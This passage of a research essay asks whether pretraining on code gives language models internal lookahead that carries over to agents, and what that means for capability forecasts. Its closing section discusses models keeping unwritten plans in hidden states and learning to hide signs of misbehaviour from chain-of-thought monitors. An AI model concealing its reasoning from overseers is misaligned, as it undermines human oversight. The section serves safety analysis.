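The Coder models generally reached the right answer and kept it through to the output more often than ordinary models of the same size. The gain was largest for loops and function calls. On a separate set of 200 questions about what programs output, the 7-billion-parameter models scored nearly the same, at 50.5% with the extra code training and 49.0% without it.

This suggests that training on code improves a model's ability to follow a program, which fits Kim and colleagues' results on entity tracking. It does not test planning, because the model had already read the whole program and the answer was the next token.

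Even a planning test on existing pairs would share a weakness of Kim and colleagues' comparison, because the code versions also trained for longer. The largest Code Llama model trained on 1 trillion more tokens than Llama 2 (*Code Llama*, 2023).

The test would be fairly easy to run, because Maar and colleagues' rhyme experiment does not need a new set of sparse features for each model. Researchers could apply it to Llama 2, Code Llama, and a copy of Llama 2 given the same amount of extra training on prose. If Code Llama prepared for its rhymes better than both of the others, that would be good evidence that learning to predict code builds planning useful outside programs. If it planned better only when writing Python, the benefit would be specific to code.

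## Whether training on code carries over to agents

The effect of training on code carries over to agents only if they plan internally in work unrelated to programming and training on code improves that planning. Researchers have examined agents' hidden states in mazes and household tasks, and have tested how code and coding practice affect agents' scores. But none of the studies below compares the hidden states of agents whose models differ only in how much code they were trained on.

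### Looking ahead on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way across a grid. The model received a text map showing the walls, its position and the goal. It reasoned in writing and then moved one square at a time. The whole map was visible, so the model could in principle have worked out the full route before its first step.

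The researchers trained small networks as probes to predict the agent's next ten moves from its hidden states. Each probe predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its guess about one move to work out the next. From hidden states just after the written reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. It predicted longer sequences better from hidden states just before the reasoning, getting all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time (chance is 0.1%) and all of the next seven right 3.8% of the time.

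Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because routes across a grid often continue in a straight line. Before the reasoning, the probe found the next move 41.5% of the time. Suppose that the agent repeats its previous move 65% of the time. A probe that then always predicted four more moves in the same direction would get all five right about

$$0.415 \times 0.65^4 \approx 7.4\%$$

of the time. The 65% is only an illustration, but it shows that a probe could match the five-move result while knowing nothing beyond the next move.

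Written reasoning also made the next move much easier for probes to predict, but it made the positions of the agent, the goal and the open squares harder to read. The accuracy of probes that reconstructed the map fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The hidden states apparently came to represent the immediate choice more clearly and the wider situation less clearly.

To test whether the agent used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its hidden states with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect on the agent's moves. Replacing every layer at once changed the moves, but only at the tokens of the map or at the last token before the move. Changing all the hidden states at the map is much like giving the agent a different map, so the effect there is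 not evidence of a stored route.

The agent therefore had some lookahead, but the evidence that it planned more than a few moves ahead is weak. Xu and colleagues also found a short horizon when they probed models during written reasoning. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* reports a longer horizon of about 25 steps, but for whether a program would work, not which actions the agent would take.

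### What remains of a written plan

An agent can also write its plan down and refer back to it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much such a plan affects an agent's later computation. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, on tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere else. Early in each task, the researchers asked the agent to list every action it intended to take.

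They recorded the agent's hidden state before each later action. Then they gave the model the same history with the request and the plan removed, and recorded the hidden state again. They measured the difference as

$$1 - \cos(h_{\text{with plan}}, h_{\text{without plan}}),$$

which is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average difference over 80 tasks was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, about a fourfold fall. For the 8B model it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

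Even so, the plan may have lasted for more than one action. Before the first action, one history ends with the plan and the other does not contain it. Before the second, both histories end with the same action and its result, so we should expect the hidden states to become more alike. The agent also writes a short thought with each action, which may repeat part of the plan, so the history without the plan may still contain some of it. Mehta and Datta note these problems, and add that removing the plan also changes the length of the history. In a small test of Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before each action, the difference grew over time to about 0.13.

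A separate experiment tested whether agents need the plan to succeed. Llama 3.1 70B completed 56.7% of 150 runs when given its full history, but 22.0% when given only its instructions and the four latest messages. Adding the plan to that shortened history gave 20.7%, or two fewer runs. The agent seems to have depended mainly on the record of what it had seen and done, which the plan could not replace. Keeping track of a changing situation may therefore matter more to an agent like this than remembering its original plan.

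In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) studied how models use their layers as agents do research, write code or work with tables. In one experiment, they skipped a layer for all the text up to a chosen point and measured how much the model's predictions after that point changed. In a programming task that they examined closely, skipping a middle or deeper layer made little difference in the first turn but a large difference by the fourth, which means that computation on earlier text had become more important for predicting later text.

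This is forward-looking computation in the broad sense, but it could involve only storing facts for later retrieval. In later turns, the layers also more often worked against what was already in the hidden state, which Cui and Luo interpret as correction. If they are right, agents keep revising their internal representation of a task, and a plan made at the start would have to persist through those revisions. But Cui and Luo did not measure how long any plan lasted. Later turns also have longer histories, so the change may come from the amount of text rather than from planning.

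### Three routes from code to better agents

Even if code training makes a model a better agent, the reason may not be internal planning. There are at least three possible routes, which predict different results:

| Route | What the model learns | Where it should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | To prepare internally for later steps | Tasks where an early choice depends on later ones, even if the agent acts in plain words |
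| Format | To write names, values and brackets in the right places | Tasks with tool calls, until other models learn the format too |
| Practice | To read, act, check the result and correct mistakes | Tasks that involve similar stages of work |

Only the planning route supports the transfer link as the hypothesis describes it. The routes can also work together, since an agent that chooses a good action because it planned well can still fail if it writes the tool call incorrectly.

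Early comparisons of agents gave mixed results. *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of agent tasks, compared Llama 2 with Code Llama, a version trained further on code. Code Llama did better on tasks with a fairly fixed procedure, such as online shopping, but worse at a digital card game. This is nearly the opposite of what the planning route predicts, since a card game rewards thinking about later turns. But the game also had long, complicated instructions, so Code Llama might have done worse because it understood the rules less well.

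*AgentBoard* (2024) reached the more favourable conclusion that training on code helped with both tools and games that require planning. But the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama completed only 2.8% of the easier games and none of the harder ones, while GPT-4 completed 54.2% and 43.3%. Any benefit from code was mostly in getting further before failing. In both comparisons, Code Llama also had the advantage of longer training.

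The same two benchmarks suggest that later training could matter as much as code. In AgentBench, Vicuna 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained on conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, performed about as well as a Code Llama model nearly three times its size. In AgentBoard, a model trained on records of agents doing household tasks and online shopping also improved on other tasks. This gives some support to the practice route, since the training involved no source code.

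### Learning to write a tool call

The most detailed recent evidence for the format route comes from two small Spanish-language models for computer security. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares VectraYX-600M, trained mostly on code and technical text, with the larger VectraYX-1B, trained mostly on web pages and other prose. Both models had to call tools by writing a special marker followed by JSON, a data format of brackets, quoted names and values.

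On the developer's usual benchmark, the models scored almost the same for tool use, 0.660 and 0.650. But the benchmark gave credit for just mentioning the right tool, so Santillana gave the models requests from their own training examples and checked whether they wrote a valid call. The smaller model did so in all six cases, usually with a sensible command that differed from the one in the training example. The larger model never did, even though it had a separate training phase of about six billion tokens, 30% of which came from a mixture that included tool use. Where a call should begin, it gave the marker for a call a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

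Santillana attributes the difference to how often code contains brackets and name-value pairs, rather than to better reasoning. The smaller model's mistakes support this. It called tools even when it should simply have answered, avoiding an unnecessary call on only 35% of questions unrelated to the tools and 9% of conceptual questions that mentioned a security flaw or a command. The model had learned how to write a call but not when one was useful, and an agent that planned its actions would need to know both.

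The larger model also learned the format after about three hours of further training on one graphics processor. It then wrote valid calls for 96% of 269 training requests, compared with 93% for the smaller model. On 166 new requests that needed a tool, the larger model chose and completed the call correctly 54% of the time, and the smaller model did so 43% of the time. If training on code gives a model an advantage with tool calls, a few hours of later training can remove it.

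It is uncertain whether code gave the smaller model its start. The two models differ in size, amount of training and order of training, and Santillana calls the comparison a natural experiment. The smaller model wrote valid tool calls after 1,000 training steps, or about 65 million tokens. It may have learned the format directly from example instructions and responses that included tool calls. The developer planned to make these examples 10% of the training mixture, but they ran out early and made up only about 0.1% of the full run. If the early mixture followed the plan, the model had seen about 6.5 million tokens of them by step 1,000, more than half of the total it saw in training.

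Code could still explain why the smaller model kept writing valid calls for another 153,000 steps with very few new examples. The larger model had memorized some calls, but it stopped producing them within 2,000 steps during a phase that was 90% prose. A better test would train otherwise identical models on different shares of code, with the same tool examples at the same points in training. Santillana proposes a similar experiment but has not run it.

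### Finished programs and the work behind them

A finished program omits most of the plans, failed attempts and corrections that went into writing it, which are the parts of programming that most resemble an agent's work. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from these missing steps than from the program itself.

The researchers started with about 300,000 software projects from GitHub. For each one, another language model generated a plausible history of its development, in which an agent described the goal, planned which files to create, read the files it needed and wrote the code. Wherever the agent read or wrote a file, the researchers inserted the real one, so only the plans and reasoning were made up.

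They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 20 billion tokens. They trained one version of the model on the finished files and another on the reconstructed steps. In each case, this material made up 12% of the training data and everything else stayed the same. They trained a third version on steps whose reasoning they had refined to make the code that followed easier to predict.

On APTBench, which tests separate skills that agents need, the average score was 29.02 with finished files, 30.10 with development steps and 29.65 with refined reasoning. The planning scores did not improve consistently:

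| Planning task | Finished files | Development steps | Refined reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with open-ended answers | 16.11 | 13.42 | 10.40 |
| Other research | 47.09 | 49.54 | 47.81 |
| Setting up software | 18.99 | 17.85 | 19.22 |
| Fixing a fault in software | 37.04 | 40.74 | 38.68 |

These four scores average 29.8 for finished files, 30.4 for development steps and 29.0 for refined reasoning. Learning from the steps helped the model plan software repairs, which is close to what the steps described. It did not improve planning in general, and planning for open-ended research got clearly worse. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the refined reasoning for how well it predicted code, so it may have suited other work less well.

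The small overall gain favours the practice route over the planning route, but Llama may have improved by imitating the newer language model that wrote the plans and reasoning. The histories were also more than twice as long as the code they contained, so the model trained on steps saw fewer projects for the same number of tokens. Any benefit from the steps had to make up for that loss.

Training on reconstructed histories may even reduce the need for internal lookahead. When a model predicts an import in a finished file, it can benefit from guessing what the later code will do. In a reconstructed history, the plan comes before the code, so the model can read the file's purpose in the text. The model learns to write plans and follow them, which is useful for an agent but doesn't require the model to hold an unwritten plan.

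Plans that look like code can help outside programming. Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-Form Planning*, trained models to write a short Python-style outline before answering. The outlines organized the answer with functions, loops and conditions, but did not have to run as code. Across 13 benchmarks, including ALFWorld, these models scored on average 25.1% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the same questions and answers without outlines. The higher-scoring models were trained directly on such plans, so the gain does not show that training on ordinary code teaches planning.

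### Training a model to predict what happens next

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to teach agents foresight directly. Before choosing an action, the agents had to write down a prediction of what would happen and an estimate of how likely they were to succeed. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could learn to do this only by imitating examples.

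One experiment trained a two-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of text from agents at work. A second version was trained on the same text with summaries added at random points. Each summary described what happened later in that agent's run and gave an estimated chance of success. The model had to predict the summary before it saw the later events, so anticipating them helped it predict every token of the summary. In ordinary code, anticipation helps with only some tokens, such as the name of a library in an import.

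Both versions then had fine-tuning, either with or without the format for writing predictions. Their average scores on questions that required searching for information were:

| Earlier training | No written predictions | Written predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent runs | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| Runs with summaries of later events | 39.9 | 41.8 |

Writing predictions slightly hurt the model trained only on ordinary runs, but helped the one trained on the summaries. Zhang and colleagues call this the format-capability gap, because a model can learn to write what looks like a prediction without being able to predict much. In one of their examples, the model trained without the summaries wrote predictions that were incoherent or wrong.

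The gap was less clear in two cases. On mathematics problems, the written format slightly helped even the model without the summaries, raising its score from 9.3 to 10.0. After standard reinforcement learning, the format also raised that model's score on the search questions by 0.9 points. But in both cases it helped the model with the summaries more, by 1.3 points on mathematics and 3.9 on search.

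Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the predictions more accurate. They rewarded the model for naming things that later appeared in the run, and for judging its chances of success well. If the model gave a probability of success $q$, the second reward was

$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A model that gave itself an 80% chance would earn 0.96 if it succeeded and lose 0.64 if it failed. With this training, the search score reached 50.6, compared with 49.1 after standard reinforcement learning.

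These results make it less likely that a model acquires useful foresight as a by-product of learning from finished code. Even 200 billion tokens of records of agents at work taught this model less about using predictions than the same records did with later events written into them. However, the model was small, and Zhang and colleagues tested only predictions that it wrote out, so they may have missed expectations it could not put into words. They also did not vary the amount of code, so the experiment shows how to train foresight but not what code contributes to it.

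### Practice on software tasks

Developers now often train models further on software tasks after pretraining, by fine-tuning them on other agents' successful runs or by reinforcement learning. Both methods give the model practice at reading files, using tools and recovering from mistakes. A benefit from this practice would be weak evidence of what the model learned by predicting code during pretraining.

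The practice does not always carry over, even to other software tasks. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B that had trained on different collections of agent runs. Three of the collections came from earlier projects and consisted mainly of fixing faults in existing software. The fourth, SWE-Playground, was their own and covered a wider range of work. They tested the models on fixing faults and on writing tests that reproduce a reported fault:

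| Training collection | Faults fixed | Faults reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.72% |
| SWE-Gym | 10.6% | 1.45% |
| R2E-Gym | 19.0% | 0.72% |
| SWE-smith | 15.2% | 0.00% |
| SWE-Playground | 17.0% | 4.48% |

Training on the earlier collections made the model much better at fixing faults but barely changed its ability to reproduce them. A person who learned to repair software by understanding it and planning the work would probably improve at both. Training on SWE-Playground led to better results at reproducing faults, but it included practice at that task, so this was not transfer either. The scores for reproducing faults are also so low that the differences between them depend on very few problems.

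Newer work has found broader gains. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on only 1,700 tasks improved a model's first-attempt success on all six outside benchmarks tested. One benchmark required hours of work, far longer than any training task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on software problems helped a model work as a coding agent even when the training did not involve acting as one. What a model learns from software tasks can therefore carry over to new tools, new problems and longer work, although all of these tests were about software.

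Researchers began asking more recently whether such training helps outside software. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research trains agents in one field, typically code or mathematics, and reports gains in that same field. To test the transfer link, researchers would also need to find out why any gain outside software occurred.

Researchers could take two models pretrained on different proportions of code, give both the same later training, and test them in ALFWorld or on a grid, where agents can act in plain language. They could then repeat the probes and interventions of Arghal and colleagues, with a baseline that accounts for straight routes. If the model trained on more code succeeded more often and also used information about later moves to choose earlier ones, that would support planning as the explanation. If it succeeded more often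 but the two models didn't differ in how they used that information, better tracking of its situation or more reliable work habits would be likelier explanations.

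## What this means for forecasts of agentic capability

If training on code taught models to plan in any kind of work, a forecaster could treat the share of code in training data much like computing power and expect better agents whenever a developer raised that share. This would only be useful if the hypothesis predicts something that other explanations of progress do not, and if the effect is large enough to matter.

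### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same computing power, one on 15% code and one on 30%. The second will almost certainly write better programs, whatever the reason, so a useful test has to use tasks outside software. If all three links hold, the second model should also be the better agent on those tasks, particularly those where an early choice limits later ones, such as booking a trip with several connections.

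Its advantage should be largest when agents cannot write their plans down, because they then have no list from which to retrieve the next step. If $S$ is the share of such tasks that an agent completes, the hypothesis predicts

$$\underbrace{S_{30\%} - S_{15\%}}_{\text{no written plans}} \;>\; \underbrace{S_{30\%} - S_{15\%}}_{\text{written plans allowed}} \;\ge\; 0.$$

For example, the model trained on more code might lead by 40% to 30% without written plans and by 62% to 60% with them. A lead of the same size in both cases would suggest another cause, such as more reliable tool calls.

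A larger benefit on longer tasks would not be enough to show that training on code improves planning. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps would complete 95% of five-step tasks and 61% of fifty-step tasks. If the rate of mistakes fell to 0.5%, those figures would rise to 98% and 78%. The gain is much larger on the long tasks, even though the agent may plan no better than before.

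### The rival forecast

Under the rival forecast, progress comes from larger training runs, reinforcement learning and written reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. It found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the focus on reinforcement learning grew. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with large improvements in how well models such as o3 and GPT-5 reason and do agentic work.

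A coincidence in time is weak evidence, as it was when Fu and colleagues credited training on code for chain-of-thought reasoning in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic published better evidence in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing next-token loss. Pachocki also released OpenAI's measurements for models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI took the test data from its own codebase and kept it out of training, so the figures show how well each pretrained model predicts unfamiliar code.

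For almost three years they hardly changed. The blog post Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

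| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses on Anthropic's test data, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for what it can do, but not a maximum. Developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything a model learns at that stage. It also doesn't reflect the benefit of written reasoning, which, Pachocki notes, does not lower perplexity.

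OpenAI's models thus became much more capable in this period without becoming much better at predicting code. So even if predicting code builds lookahead, an increase in that lookahead is unlikely to explain the gain in capability. Reinforcement learning may still have made use of lookahead that GPT-4 already had.

Pretraining has mattered more in 2026. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI might have increased the share of code in its training data, which would lower the loss on code even if the models learned nothing useful outside code. The test set is also small, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the sudden change is a measurement artifact, though its author doubts this.

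### How long a task agents can complete

Forecasters often rely on measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. If $h$ is the horizon and $t$ is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

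$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $\beta$ averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. An agent with a four-hour horizon thus has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and about a 65% chance of completing a two-hour one.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide partly because the newest models fail few of METR's tasks (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. These tests therefore cannot reliably measure the horizons of the strongest current agents.

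Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares them with other kinds of work, using published benchmark scores:

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through web pages and screens | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
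| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

These horizons are out of date, and METR warns that the individual estimates are noisy, but the comparison is still useful. If the horizon for computer use was 50 times shorter, it had to double $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ times to catch up. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of about two years.

The similar growth rates do not show that skills learned from code carry over to computer use, because the same models produce both trends, and each new generation tends to have more computing power, more reinforcement learning and different data. Any of these could raise both horizons. The gap between the horizons is not evidence against transfer either. According to the developers' analysis of one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures, and such clicks would stop even an agent that planned perfectly.

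A long time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent plans far ahead. METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent can't plan those repairs in advance because it doesn't yet know what the problems are. It has to remember what it has tried and keep track of how the system has changed.

### A worked example

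Suppose a forecaster gives the reward link a probability of 80%. If it holds, they give the structure link 40%, and if both hold, they give the transfer link 25%. The probability that all three hold is

$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.08.$$

Suppose also that, if the links all hold, doubling the code share from 15% to 30% raises an agent's success rate on long tasks outside software from 50% to 55%. With an 8% chance that they all hold, the expected gain is 8% of five percentage points, or 0.4 points. These numbers are only illustrations, but their order is sensible because there is some theory and evidence for the reward link, while no study has tested the transfer link directly.

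Under METR's formula with $\beta$ at 0.6, going from 50% to 55% takes about a third of a doubling in the time horizon. At one doubling every four months, that is about six weeks of progress. Multiplying by the 8% chance that the hypothesis is true gives an expected gain of about three days. More generous probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50% multiply to a 31.5% chance, which gives an expected gain of about two weeks.

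Even the sign of the effect is uncertain, because the extra code replaces other text, and models trained on more code usually know somewhat less about the world. If the lost knowledge lowered an agent's score by half a point, we would expect doubling the code share to lower the score by 0.1 points on balance. The effect on some tasks may also reverse as models get larger. Forecasters should count separately any help that code gives with tool calls.

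In this example, the forecast would change most with research on whether lookahead learned from code carries over to other work. Proving that it carries over whenever it exists would raise the combined probability from 8% to 32%, whereas proving the reward link would raise it only to 10%.

A forecaster would also need to know the share of code in the training data, which leading developers rarely disclose. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much AI research their models do, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power, but it did not mention the composition of training data. Outsiders also cannot infer the share of code from a jump in capability. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic credited human research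 for the unusually large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview but kept the details private. If that research included finding a better data mixture, forecasters would probably have counted the gain as algorithmic progress without knowing whether code contributed.

### Predicting which models will make good agents

Forecasters can predict performance without knowing its cause. For example, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicts scores on agent benchmarks without needing information about the training data. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and then uses that rating to predict the benchmark scores.

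Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, try to predict from a pretrained model how good an agent it will become after further training. Testing it as an agent straight away is uninformative, because models at this stage can rarely operate the tools. The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, therefore start from successful runs by stronger agents:

1. They replay a run in which an agent solved a programming task, and repeat the tests after every change to the code.
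2. They find the decisive step, which is the first change that makes the program pass.
3. They show the pretrained model everything that happened before that step, and test what it makes of the situation.

They score the model in three ways. The first is its ordinary prediction loss on the agent's decisive action, measured in bits per byte to adjust for length. The second is how often it picks that action from a list of four, where the other three failed the tests. The third is whether the model passes the step itself in at least one of several attempts.

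Yu and colleagues applied these scores to ten pretrained models and compared the rankings with how well the finished versions did on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical:

| Score | Runs from DeepSWE | Runs from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the decisive action | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Choosing among four actions | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Passing within 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

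With ten models, swapping three pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.964. The correlation was far lower for ordinary programming exercises, at 0.091 for MBPP and −0.394 for HumanEval. The best of the older benchmarks, RepoBench, which tests code completion using several files, reached 0.830.

But ten models is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval around 0.867 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, which is too wide to establish that every new score is better than RepoBench. The finished models had also been trained further in different ways. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the pretrained models identical fine-tuning, all three scores based on one set of runs ranked them correctly, but a random ranking of three models has a one in six chance of being correct. Some scores based on other runs matched the actual order less well.

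Two details bear on why code might help agents. First, the prediction score was more accurate when it excluded the formatting of tool calls. This fits Santillana's finding that a model can learn the format quickly in later training, so an early advantage in formatting is weak evidence of how good an agent the model will become. Second, the score was more accurate when it covered only the decisive step (0.964, compared with 0.915 for all steps). An average over a whole text, like perplexity, may therefore hide the few predictions that matter most to an agent.

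A model can score well without unwritten planning, because it sees everything the stronger agent wrote in earlier steps. If the agent had described the repair before making it, the model could retrieve the answer from that description. All the tasks involve software or the command line, and the researchers did not compare models by the share of code in their training data. Others could adapt the method to test for transfer by taking successful runs of household tasks, deleting the agent's written plans, and checking whether models pretrained on more code better predict the decisive action. This would avoid the expense of turning every model into an agent.

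### Plans that overseers cannot read

Unwritten planning also matters for safety, even if it changes forecasts little. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading what a model writes as it reasons. This works best when the model has to write a plan down to follow it. A model that could hold a long plan in its hidden states might leave the important part out of its written reasoning, even if everything it wrote was true.

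Xu and colleagues struggled to find plans that reached more than a few tokens ahead, which is somewhat reassuring. But the strongest models are much larger than the ones they tested, and larger models usually do better on tests of planning.

Written reasoning can also become less trustworthy during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If the reward depends on a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to make that reasoning look good and leave out signs of misbehaviour. But it would still have to keep track of a complicated plan to carry it out without mentioning it, and a greater capacity for unwritten planning would make that easier. A developer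 who used code to strengthen lookahead would therefore have good reason to test how well the model completes long tasks when it cannot write down its reasoning.
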